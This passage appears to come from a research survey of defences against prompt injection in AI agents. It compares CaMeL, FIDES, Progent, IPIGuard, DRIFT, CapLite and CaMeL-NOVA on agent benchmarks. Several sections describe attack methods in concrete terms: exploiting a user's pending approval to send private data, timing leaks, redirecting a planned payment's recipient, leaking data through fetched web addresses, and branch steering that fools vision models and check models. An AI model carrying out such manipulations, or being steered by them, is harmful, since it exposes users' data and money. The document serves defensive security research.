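| Total | 97 | 49 | 26 | 22 |

The Banking result, 6 of 16 (37.5%), matches what Garby and colleagues found with two other models. In Travel, the policies blocked almost nothing, probably because 22 of its 28 tools only read data. The number of tasks lost to the policies therefore depends on how often users want the agent to act on something it has read.

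Other systems with similar policies have the same problem. Garby and colleagues cite results for TypeGuard, which enforces its rules through the type system of the programming language Haskell. On the Slack suite, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow, and suggested asking the user to confirm those flows.

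### Asking the user for approval

The blocked tasks give a rough idea of how often a user would have to decide. If CaMeL had turned each refusal into a request for approval, the user would have faced at least one request in 26 of the 97 tasks, including half of the Banking tasks. These runs contained no attacks, so every request would have concerned a legitimate task. The user could have approved them all without reading and made no mistakes, which would have given them little reason to read later requests carefully.

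A simulated benchmark cannot show whether people read approval requests. Tallam and Miller warn of prompt fatigue, in which users approve warnings by reflex, and cite a 2016 article on security fatigue in general. They report no observations of people using CaMeL.

#### Approving a tool

The protection also depends on what the user approves. In an example from Dongol, Alice's assistant reads an email, waits for her to approve a reply and then sends it. Her approval permits the next use of the email tool, whatever the message contains. The assistant also holds private data that it has no reason to send, and her approval would cover a message containing that data.

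An attacker emails an instruction to send this data. The model follows the instruction after Alice has approved her reply but before the assistant sends that reply. The software that checks calls finds an unused approval and lets the attacker's message through. This uses up the approval, so the software then blocks Alice's reply.

#### Approving the exact call

Alice can close this gap by approving the exact arguments of the call. The software then allows a message only if it matches the reply she approved, so it normally blocks the injected one.

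A small timing leak remains. If the private data is identical to Alice's reply, the injected message matches the approval and goes out, and the software blocks the planned reply as a duplicate. The attacker receives the same text whether or not the two match, but it arrives one step earlier when they do. An attacker who can measure the timing can therefore tell whether they match. Each approved message reveals at most that one fact, so the leak matters mainly when the private data has few possible values.

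Both examples apply only if a model exposed to the attacker's text can request a tool call, as FIDES's planner model can after it inspects a variable. In CaMeL, an injection would instead have to change a value in a planned call, such as Bob's address, and the user might approve the call without noticing the change.

### Risk tiers

Tallam and Miller propose reducing the number of requests by sorting actions into three tiers:

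- **Green:** The agent may read public or openly shared data after a basic check of its source.
- **Yellow:** Changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
- **Red:** Actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as emails and bank transfers, need the full policy check and approval through more than one factor.

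They did not test this scheme on an agent. They cite a guide to access control from the US standards agency NIST for their claim that similar tiers preserve over 90% of legitimate workflows and block all simulated attacks. That claim concerns cloud testbeds, not language-model agents, so it is little evidence of how CaMeL would perform.

The tiers would do little for the tasks that CaMeL's policies hinder most. Paying a bill from a file and emailing an address found in a document are both red, so the full checks would still apply. The benefit would come from the other two tiers, and a person would have to assign every tool to a tier. Even classifying the move of a private file to a shared folder as yellow is debatable, since it can expose the file to many people.

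### Rules that cover the whole plan

*CaMeLoT* checks rules about the order of actions, such as the one that requires human approval before an agent disconnects a computer. Nikolaou and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In simplified form, the approval rule reads

**AG**(disconnect → approval requested earlier).

**AG** means that the statement holds at every point on every possible path through the program.

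*CaMeLoT* converts the planner model's program into a diagram of its possible states. Each state records which tools the program would have called by that point and which values may be untrusted. A model checker then searches all paths through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, *CaMeLoT* prompts the planner model with a description of the path to get a corrected program. This happens before any tool runs, so there is nothing to undo.

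Some facts, such as who is invited to a calendar event, are unknown until the program runs. *CaMeLoT* treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted and relies on CaMeL's own checks to determine who may read it. Excluding the parts that depend on readers, it could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies.

The early check did not make more tasks possible. In the AgentDojo comparison, 42 tasks passed under both systems, seven only under CaMeL and nine only under CaMeLoT. In use, a program would have to pass both sets of checks, which suggests about 42 completed tasks compared with CaMeL's 49. Corrections might recover some of the lost tasks by adding a missing approval step, but they cannot make a bill's account number trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues had switched corrections off except for unsupported code.

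Nikolaou and colleagues also tested *CaMeLoT* with programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for a security team. Each of four tests paired a sound request with one designed to produce a bad plan, for example by telling the agent to skip approval because time was short. *CaMeLoT* caught all four bad plans and CaMeL caught none. The danger came from the user's own request, so the tests are better evidence that *CaMeLoT* can enforce workplace procedures than that it can defend against injection.

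People still have to write the workplace security rules. An optional feature uses a model to derive extra rules from each request. It identified exactly the required side effects in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

### Policies drafted by a model and checked before use

A model can also draft the policies before the agent goes into service, leaving time for software and people to check them.

#### Translating written rules into Cedar

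Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use this approach to translate an organisation's written rules into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. They work at Sondera, a company that sells security for agents. In their system, a model drafts the policy from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the written rules. Ordinary software checks the draft for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another model judges whether the draft matches the meaning of the original, and the first model revises it in response.

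The test used *MedAgentBench*, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. Earlier researchers had used GPT-5.2 to help prepare 88 safety rules for it and had hand-written code to enforce 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues report that their automatically drafted policies covered substantially more of the 88 rules. They checked the policies against recordings of earlier runs and did not run an agent under them.

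On ordinary tasks, with no attempt to manipulate the agent, the policies blocked 253 of the 259 recorded runs that tried to change a record, across three versions of the agent's tools. The two rules that triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. A live agent might respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but a recording cannot, so the test does not show how many tasks a live agent would finish.

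The automatic checks can all miss a policy that is too strict, because such a policy can still be valid, consistent and faithful to the written rules. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may switch off a policy that gets in the way too often. They chose Cedar partly because security engineers can read and audit the resulting policies. Those engineers would need to check whether the translation is accurate and how much work the rules prevent.

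#### Checking the rules with a solver

In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) go further by measuring finished tasks. Their agent chooses each action as it goes and is not divided into planner and quarantined models. *ActGov* checks every tool call before it runs. A model drafts the policies in advance from tool descriptions, records of ordinary tasks and examples of failures.

*ActGov* describes each call with a fixed set of fields, such as the kind of action, whether an argument came from an untrusted source and whether an approval is outstanding. Each field has a limited number of possible values, so Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, can search all the combinations. It looks for a record *r* and a decision *v* that satisfy

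Possible(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Safe(*r*, *v*).

Z3 checks whether the draft policies could produce a decision that breaks a safety requirement. If they could, the model revises the draft. If not, the draft goes to an administrator for approval.

The proof covers the policies but not the accuracy of the records. While the agent runs, a language model fills in some fields of those records, including an argument's source when software cannot determine it directly. If the model wrongly marks an attacker's account number as coming from the user, a correct policy may allow the payment. The safety requirements must also be right, because Z3 checks only the requirements it is given.

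Zhang and colleagues tested *ActGov* on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in which the agent must sometimes follow instructions from third parties. They used half of the attack pairs in each benchmark for drafting and the other half for testing. GPT-5.5 drafted the main policies over ten rounds, with human review. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, the share of tasks completed without an attack was:

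| Tested on | No defence | Policies drafted for this benchmark | Policies drafted for the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |
| AgentDyn | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |

Policies drafted for the same benchmark kept attack success at or below 0.7%. Transferred policies kept it at zero, but they also prevented most legitimate work. Having a model draft the policies therefore saves labour, but each setting still needs its own.

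The AgentDyn result may also somewhat overstate the policies' performance. The scores without attacks are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the test included all 60 user tasks. If so, the model that drafted the policies had already seen some of the tasks Zhang and colleagues tested them on.

In a further experiment on AgentDyn, Zhang and colleagues removed the human review, halved the data used to draft the policies and cut the process to five rounds. The agent completed 53.3% of tasks under policies written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 31.7% and 28.3% under policies written by two other models. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7% with all three. The experiment can't isolate the effect of human review because all three changes were made at once. Attack tests alone would not have distinguished the most useful policies from the least useful. To compare usefulness, an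 administrator needs a representative set of legitimate tasks from the workplace where the agent will run.

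## Can a model write the program or the policy itself?

When a model drafts a policy in advance, a solver and an administrator can check it before the agent starts work. Nobody has that chance when the model writes the rules for a single request while the user waits. CaMeL already depends on this kind of writing, since its planner model produces a new program for every request. Three other defences depend on a different document, also written by the agent's own model:

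| Defence | What the model writes | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A program | The interpreter runs it and checks calls against hand-written policies |
| Progent | A list of permitted tools and arguments | Software blocks every call that is not on the list |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | Software follows the graph and adds only calls that read data |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls and a checklist of arguments | Software compares each call with them, and a model judges risky departures |

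Xu and colleagues call each of these documents a security artifact, because the system enforces whatever the model has put in it.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and adds a check between the agent and its tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to do the tasks Alice listed in an email. Based on that request, a model writes a policy that permits only a search for the email. The email then asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the policy has to permit more actions.

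Progent updates the policy in two steps. A model first decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether the call could make an update necessary. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy. An injection in the result could influence this step, so the solver Z3 compares the two versions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, Progent automatically accepts a new policy *P*′ only when

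*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other update needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot grow unnoticed. This guarantee does not cover a first policy that is already too broad.

With GPT-4o in both roles, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee had no effect. The initial policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5%. A careful human reviewer reduced it to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

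*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's updates for relying on prompt wording and recommends using a separate model to evaluate them, which would keep the judgement out of the agent's conversation. But the reason for an expansion is often in untrusted text, as with Alice's list, so the second model may need to read that text too.

### IPIGuard

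In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model plans its tool calls before any tool runs and marks which calls need the results of others. It leaves unknown arguments blank and fills them in as results arrive. It may add calls later only if they read data, for example to search more chat channels for a message.

An injection therefore cannot add a payment, but it could change the recipient of a planned one, as in the attack on Bob's address. IPIGuard has no labels to catch this. Instead, it prompts the model to write any instruction it finds in the data as a separate new call. The software reports that this call succeeded without running it, and the model then returns to the original arguments.

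With GPT-4o-mini, this trick reduced the attack success rate from 4.77% to 0.64%. It depends on the model recognising instructions, so a false account number presented as ordinary data might never trigger it.

### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the shortest sequence of calls that would complete the task, along with the required arguments. If the user asked for a flight from Paris to London, comparing a call with those arguments would expose a booking to New York. When the agent departs from the sequence, DRIFT allows calls that only read data, but a model checks whether calls that change data or contact outsiders fit the user's request. Another model removes instructions that conflict with that request from tool results.

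The team added these parts one at a time to an agent using GPT-4o-mini. The fixed plan reduced attack success from 30.67% to 2.14%, but benign utility fell from 63.55% to 43.22%. Letting a model approve departures from the plan restored utility to 58.48% but raised attack success to 5.41%. Filtering the tool results then reduced attack success to 1.35%, with utility at 57.29%. Much of DRIFT's final security therefore comes from a filter, the kind of defence dual-model designs were meant to replace.

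### Results on 15 open-weight models

The developers of these systems tested them mainly with large models hosted by AI companies. Xu and colleagues ran them on the same 15 open-weight models as their undefended agents. Thirteen had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, the learned numbers that give a rough measure of a model's size, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. Within each run, the same model filled every role. Each defence faced 929 attacked runs per model, or 13,935 in total. The table gives averages over the 15 models and includes CapLite, the team's own defence:

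| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Tokens per run | Utility under attack per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 2,322 | 28,000 | 1.79 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 676 | 63,400 | 0.64 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 435 | 60,500 | 0.59 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 214 | 28,100 | 1.24 |
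| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 20 | 93,700 | 0.29 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 0 | 17,100 | 1.69 |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The last column divides utility, in percentage points, by thousands of tokens.

#### Admitted attacks and lost tasks

Xu and colleagues explain these results by what the artifact controls. An error can let an attack through if the artifact decides what is allowed, but causes the task to fail instead if the artifact decides what runs.

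With CaMeL, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program on eight of the 15 models, even after up to ten rounds of repair. On Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs failed this way because the model returned no code. In one Slack task, Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls without running any tools. Yet only 20 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on LFM2.5-2.6B.

The repairs also explain part of CaMeL's cost. Gemma-4-12B, which usually wrote working programs, needed 36,100 tokens per run, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 211,600.

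Broken programs account for only part of CaMeL's lost tasks. Gemma-4-12B failed to produce a working program in only 3.3% of runs, but its benign utility fell from 81.4% without a defence to 53.6% with CaMeL. The rest of the loss must come from programs that ran but did not complete the task, and from CaMeL's policies.

Progent's policies let through attacks on 14 of the 15 models, including 132 on Qwen3-32B, and also reduced average benign utility by almost 16 percentage points. The same permission list can include the attacker's action and omit one that the user needs.

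IPIGuard fits the distinction less neatly. Its graph decides what runs, much like CaMeL's program, but attacks succeeded on 13 models, probably because IPIGuard lets the model fill in arguments from untrusted text without CaMeL's labels and hand-written policies. Because a person rather than a model wrote those policies, they help keep a bad CaMeL program from becoming a successful attack.

#### Zeros that come from inaction

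DRIFT recorded no successful attacks on four models, but it completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of attacked tasks on them. It therefore avoided attacks by failing to act, as CaMeL did on Granite-4.2-8B. Excluding these cases, DRIFT has no clean results and CaMeL has 11.

Gemma-4-E2B was the only model on which Progent allowed no attacks. The model was active enough, but its agent allowed only six attacks even without a defence, so Progent had little to stop. On Llama-3.1-8B, IPIGuard allowed 71 attacks, more than double the 33 allowed without a defence.

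#### Attacks through read-only tools

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT all treat reading as mostly harmless. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption on eight models with an injection that tells the agent to put private text in an attacker's web address and fetch it. As with a planted image address, the request itself leaks the text. They also planted records that matched the description in the user's request, such as a second file with the same name.

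| Attack | No defence | Progent | IPIGuard | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an attacker's address | 85 of 168 | 21 of 168 | 69 of 168 | 0 of 168 | 0 of 168 |
| Plant a matching record | 49 of 104 | 32 of 104 | 43 of 104 | 2 of 104 | 0 of 104 |

IPIGuard barely reduced either attack. For the first, its rule for adding calls gives the injection the tool it needs.

### CapLite's fixed rules

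CapLite still uses a model to plan, but ordinary code sets the policy on what is allowed. The code derives this policy from each tool's name, description and parameter list. Verbs such as "get" and "search" mark a tool as read-only, while "send" and "pay" mark it as a write, a call that changes something. If the code cannot classify a tool, CapLite refuses to use it.

The code also classifies the arguments of each write. It treats free text, dates and fixed choices less strictly. Everything else, such as a recipient, an amount or a file, is an authority argument, which determines whom or what the call affects. Web addresses count as authority arguments even in read-only tools, which is why the attacker's address failed.

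A run then proceeds as follows:

1. The planner model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It commits to a list of at most ten calls, leaving placeholders for unknown values.
2. A reading stage looks up information with read-only tools. It can adapt to what it finds but cannot add a write.
3. Code extracts possible values from the results, and the model chooses among them. For an authority argument, code offers only values that also appear in the request.
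4. The model writes any message text.
5. Before each write, code checks every authority argument against the request. A match must be exact, so a request that mentions 100 does not permit a payment of 1.

CapLite guarantees that it carries out only writes on the planner's list, in order and without skipping any, though it may stop before the end. It also guarantees that every authority argument is a value stated in the request, unless the user has confirmed it. Both guarantees hold even if injected text completely controls the model during the later stages.

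In the example, Bob's address appears only in the meeting notes, so CapLite would stop and ask the user. If the user had typed the address, nothing in the notes could replace it.

The check on authority arguments and the ban on the planner adding writes after reading the data are both necessary. Removing the check let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed across eight models, and raised benign utility from 25.6% to 31.2%. Lifting the ban let 53 attacks succeed, because an attacker could build a new action from values the user had mentioned.

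#### What CapLite gives up

CapLite's utility under attack was 29.0%, about 21 percentage points below the undefended agent's. Its plan is a list of calls and cannot loop over records or branch on their contents. For example, it cannot pay each unpaid bill in a folder when the number of bills is unknown.

Most failures had more to do with the models. Of 1,046 failed runs without attacks, 43% had a missing or incorrect write in the plan. In another 38%, the plan ran without being stopped but the task still failed, often because the agent answered a question incorrectly. Requests for confirmation were the main cause of only 8%. The experiment counted each request as a failure, although a real user could have answered it.

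The guarantee also does not stop injected text from changing the body of a message, the date of an event or the agent's final answer. In one Travel case, which is not among the 929 counted, the agent repeated a sentence planted in a hotel review.

The derived policy agreed with reference labels on whether each of AgentDojo's 74 tools reads or writes. It would need to be as accurate on tools named by other developers, and a tool with an unfamiliar verb in its name would be unusable until someone added that verb to the list. Extending the list is still far less work than writing a policy for each tool.

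CapLite's average utility is close to CaMeL's mainly because some models could not write the programs CaMeL needs. Under attack, CapLite's utility was 21.3 points higher than CaMeL's on Granite-4.2-8B but 13.5 points lower on Gemma-4-12B. On the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, CapLite scored 46.2% and CaMeL 47.5%.

### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Xu and colleagues did not test the leading hosted models. They also switched off extended reasoning and capped most model replies at 2,048 tokens, which may have made programs harder to write. Their figures for CaMeL's broken programs are therefore weak evidence of how often a much stronger planner would write broken programs.

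Within the Gemma-4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% on the smallest model to 3.3% on the largest. Across all 15 models, however, no type of artifact failure showed a significant trend with capability, though a sample this small could reveal only a strong trend.

Strong models still differ in how well they plan harder tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer, which requires longer programs with more branches. On a very small set of tasks, GPT-5 performed by far the best, followed by Grok-4, ahead of models that included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer model was therefore not always a better planner.

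Permissions written by larger models have performed better than those in the small-model study. In tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks on Progent succeeded less than 5% of the time with every hosted model they tried as the policy writer. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to keep rewriting injections based on whether they succeeded. It tested five defences that had nearly stopped the standard attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, and the rewritten attacks got past all but Progent.

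But more capable models can make these defences less safe. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, attack success under Progent and IPIGuard rose with model size, as it did without a defence. An and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed only IPIGuard's planner. They kept Qwen2.5-7B to carry out the plan but replaced it as planner with OpenAI's o4-mini, which raised benign utility from 35.05% to 51.55% and attack success from 0.16% to 3.66%. A better plan probably contains more working actions for an attacker to redirect.

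Larger tool sets are another difficulty. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that the number of tasks completed falls sharply under Progent on their benchmark, which offers about 33 tools per task compared with AgentDojo's 20. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing accurate permissions for so many tools.

A stronger model may choose better among those tools, but some requests don't contain enough information for a precise policy. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user doesn't name an action and tells the agent to do whatever a document says. The model then has to write permissions for actions it can learn about only from untrusted text.

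## Which tasks cannot be planned before the data is read?

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list might include a payment, a calendar event or three different messages. A planner model that isn't allowed to read the email cannot determine which tools the task needs, how often to call them or in what order, so it cannot write the program.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the mailbox, files and other stored data are in state *d*. The task is data-independent if

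⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*,

which means that at least one sequence works in every state. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use the term more narrowly, for tasks in which the untrusted data itself specifies the actions.

### Branches the planner can foresee

The two definitions disagree about tasks with a choice in them. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. This is data-dependent by their definition, because some mailboxes need an event and others don't. Yet a planner model can write the whole program without seeing any email (the tool names here are made up):

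```python
emails = read_emails(3)
if ask_quarantined("Is there a meeting request?", emails, bool):
    details = ask_quarantined("Extract the details.", emails, Event)
    create_event(details)
```

The same approach breaks down on the to-do list:

```python
email = find_email("to-do list")
tasks = ask_quarantined("What are the tasks?", email, list[str])
for task in tasks:
    ...  # which tool?
```

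The planner model could write a branch for every tool, but the contents of the list could then trigger any action, as in the banking test by Garby and colleagues.

Tasks therefore fall into three groups:

| Group | Example | What the planner can write in advance | What untrusted text can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague | Every call | The content of the summary |
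| Foreseeable branches | Create an event if an email proposes a meeting | Every call, some under a condition | Whether to create the event, and its details |
| Plan set by the data | Do what the to-do list in an email says | Only the steps that read the list | Which tools to call, how often and in what order |

FIDES can handle the middle group with yes-or-no answers or a choice from a fixed list, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". For the to-do list, its planner model would have to read the text directly, and a trusted-action policy would then block any consequential call, such as a payment.

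### How common are these tasks?

Costa and colleagues classified all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Suite | Fixed plan, no model needs to read the data | Fixed plan, quarantined model reads the data | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

Li and colleagues, who built the *AgentDyn* benchmark, count only six AgentDojo tasks that require the agent to plan as it goes. Tasks with foreseeable branches probably account for most of the difference between 20 and six. By either count, AgentDojo contains few of the tasks that are hardest for CaMeL, so a good score on it is weak evidence that CaMeL can handle them.

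Many of FIDES's failures in the Banking suite were deliberate refusals of tasks that tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The policy unexpectedly allowed one task it should have blocked, in which the user wanted the password changed if a suspicious transaction appeared. The planner model had access to the trusted amounts and dates but not the untrusted subject lines. It classified one transaction as suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password without reading any subject lines. This did not break the policy because the decision rested only on trusted data.

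### One plan for many screens

An agent that operates a desktop computer appears to need new instructions at every step. It looks at a screenshot, clicks somewhere and looks again. The screen may show an attacker's advertisement or forum post, so the planner model must not see it and loses this feedback.

Foerster and colleagues argue that the screens are more predictable than they seem. The number of possible screens is practically unlimited, but at any given step a planner can foresee most of the situations that matter. A browser is either open or closed, and a cookie notice may or may not cover the page. Their version of CaMeL, called CaMeL-NOVA, writes one long program with a branch for each situation. The program repeats three steps:

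1. **Observe:** A quarantined vision model describes the screen, or other code lists the elements on the page.
2. **Verify:** A quarantined language model compares that description with a situation the planner predicted, and returns "OK", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN".
3. **Act:** The interpreter takes the matching branch and clicks or types, using screen coordinates from the vision model.

One task reads "Browse the natural products database" and gives no hint of what is on the screen. GPT-5's plan has separate branches for an open website, an empty browser tab and a bare desktop. If it finds a cookie notice, it tries four descriptions of the button that dismisses it. On an open website, it tries the site's search box first and searches the web only if the resulting page looks irrelevant.

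Nearly every browser task needs some of these routines, so Foerster and colleagues put them in the planner model's standing instructions. The table compares average plans with and without this guidance:

| Per plan | AgentDojo | Desktop tasks, basic instructions | Desktop tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

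About half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that never run, but they are worth writing. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, the agent completed 35 with the new instructions and 11 with the basic ones.

#### Results on OSWorld

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Foerster and colleagues first ran three undefended agents, with one attempt of at most 15 steps per task. They then tested CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks each agent had solved, using the same model to read the screen:

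| Model reading the screen | Solved without a defence | Solved by CaMeL-NOVA, first attempt | Solved by CaMeL-NOVA, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The paper's headline claim, that the defended agent keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, comes from the last cell, which compares five attempts by the defended agent with one by the undefended agent. With the same number of attempts each, the figure is 28.4%. Claude's published OSWorld score is 58.1% with up to 50 steps, compared with 37.7% under the 15-step limit.

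Counting the best of five attempts also assumes there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. On a real computer, a failed attempt may already have changed files or settings.

CaMeL-NOVA's success with Claude varied widely between programs. Over five attempts, it completed 11 of 12 tasks in the code editor VS Code and 7 of 8 in the mail program Thunderbird, but only 4 of 13 in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program and none of 4 in the media player VLC.

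Foerster and colleagues tested the defence on the whole benchmark with only one model, the small UI-TARS. They report a 19% improvement, from 24.4% to 29.0%, but this again compares several attempts with the defence, here three, to one attempt without it. Both scores also include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes because its scripts cannot check them. On the other 339 tasks, the undefended agent solved 60 in one attempt, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 in one attempt and 77 in three.

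These results show that many desktop tasks belong in the middle group. The screen varies, but the user has stated the goal and the planner can guess most of the steps. The guess can still fail on tasks like the natural products one, which starts on a drug information site where no obvious link leads to the right page. The agent has to go through a general drugs page and then a list of categories. Foerster and colleagues accept that their method cannot help when untrusted text determines the actions, as in the to-do list example.

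#### Redundancy checks

CaMeL-NOVA has no policies on tool calls. An email tool always sends email, but a click can log in, delete a file or open an attacker's site, depending on what is under the pointer. An attacker who deceives the vision model can therefore still use branch steering, which sends the program down a branch the attacker chooses.

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch this with two checks. In the first, another model compares the proposed click with the page structure, the browser's own record of the elements on the page. In the second, another vision model checks whether the answer fits the screenshot and the original instruction. If either model flags a possible attack, the program stops.

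Neither check was reliable. In tests with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the page-structure check flagged 6 of 10 runs. The second vision model flagged 5 of 10 in a harder version that also disguised the page structure. On 17 harmless tasks, the page-structure check raised 4 false alarms and the second model raised 3, mostly by mistaking real cookie notices for fake ones. Both also missed an attack that altered the pixels of a banner so that the first vision model gave a wrong but plausible answer.

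#### The token bill

The same 17 tasks give a price for each arrangement, with up to five attempts per task for the defended agents:

| Agent | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.80 million | 13,000 | Not priced |
| CaMeL | 2.95 million | 456,000 | $5.40 |
| CaMeL with page-structure check | 8.44 million | 606,000 | $11.57 |
| CaMeL with both checks | 10.93 million | 982,000 | $18.37 |
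| FIDES | 51.72 million | 1.87 million | $76.07 |

UI-TARS ran locally in every arrangement, so this table counts its tokens as free. CaMeL without checks cost about 32 cents per task. The planner model accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40 because it wrote long programs. The page-structure check alone more than doubled the cost, which is expensive for a check that missed four in ten attacks.

In tests by Foerster and colleagues, a planner that reacted to each answer did little better than a plan written in advance with enough branches. They let FIDES's planner model see yes-or-no answers about the screen, with limits on how often it could ask. It solved 40 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks within five attempts, while CaMeL, which plans in advance, solved 39. FIDES also used far more tokens, because every step sent the full history to the planner model again.

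### Tasks that take shape along the way

Li and colleagues designed *AgentDyn* so that every task requires the agent to change its plan as it learns more and to follow at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. AgentDojo mostly lacks such tasks. *AgentDyn* has 20 tasks each in shopping, software repositories and daily life. They take an average of 7.1 steps across 3.17 applications, compared with 3.49 steps and 1.38 applications in AgentDojo.

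The 560 attack cases place injections where an outsider could plausibly put them. On a web page, for example, the attack appears in an advertising banner rather than in the owner's own text. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate:

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 37.8 | 30.0 / 0.8 | 6.7 / 1.7 | 0 / 0 |
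| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 / 20.6 | 36.7 / 1.1 | 25.0 / 1.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 / 11.9 | 33.3 / 3.1 | 13.3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 / 11.9 | 11.7 / 5.9 | 3.3 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models, so its perfect security record has no practical value here. DRIFT did best of the three because it lets a model approve departures from the plan. A simpler defence, which before the task begins removes every tool that looks irrelevant, completed at most 8.3% of tasks because it often removed tools the agent would need later.

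Li and colleagues chose older models because newer ones have probably learned to resist the standard attack. They told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the user could not approve a blocked call. The zero may also overstate the difficulty for CaMeL. A login request is about as predictable as a cookie notice, and a planner model with instructions like CaMeL-NOVA's might have written a branch for it, though nobody has reported testing this.

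Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks. Li and colleagues consider this a more practical balance than any of the system designs, but it offers no guarantee.

### Reading in a disposable branch

If a plan cannot cover everything, the planner model has to learn something from the data as it goes. This is a problem in FIDES because reading untrusted text permanently changes the conversation's label. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that no further reading can undo this in their own label system. An agent refused permission to email someone therefore cannot get it by looking up more data.

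APPA therefore responds to a refusal with a list of possible remedies, which ordinary software finds by searching the transitions that the deployer has registered:

- The agent can first complete a missing step, such as a required review.
- A person or an authorised program can approve the exact call once, without changing any labels.
- Trusted software can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
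- The agent can do the reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of its conversation.

The child branch starts with the parent's label, so it cannot be used to remove the label from secrets the parent has already read. The parent fixes the form of the answer before it opens anything untrusted. The answer can be a yes-or-no value, a bounded number or a choice from a closed list, but not free text. Software checks the answer against this form and discards the rest of the branch.

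Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that has to read a public issue page and then update an internal database. Reading the page directly would block the update, so a child branch reads it and returns a ticket number, a severity level and the affected component. An attacker who controls the page can still make the child return a wrong severity, and whoever deploys the system decides whether to treat the values as trusted. Discarding the branch doesn't undo anything it did outside the conversation, such as sending a message.

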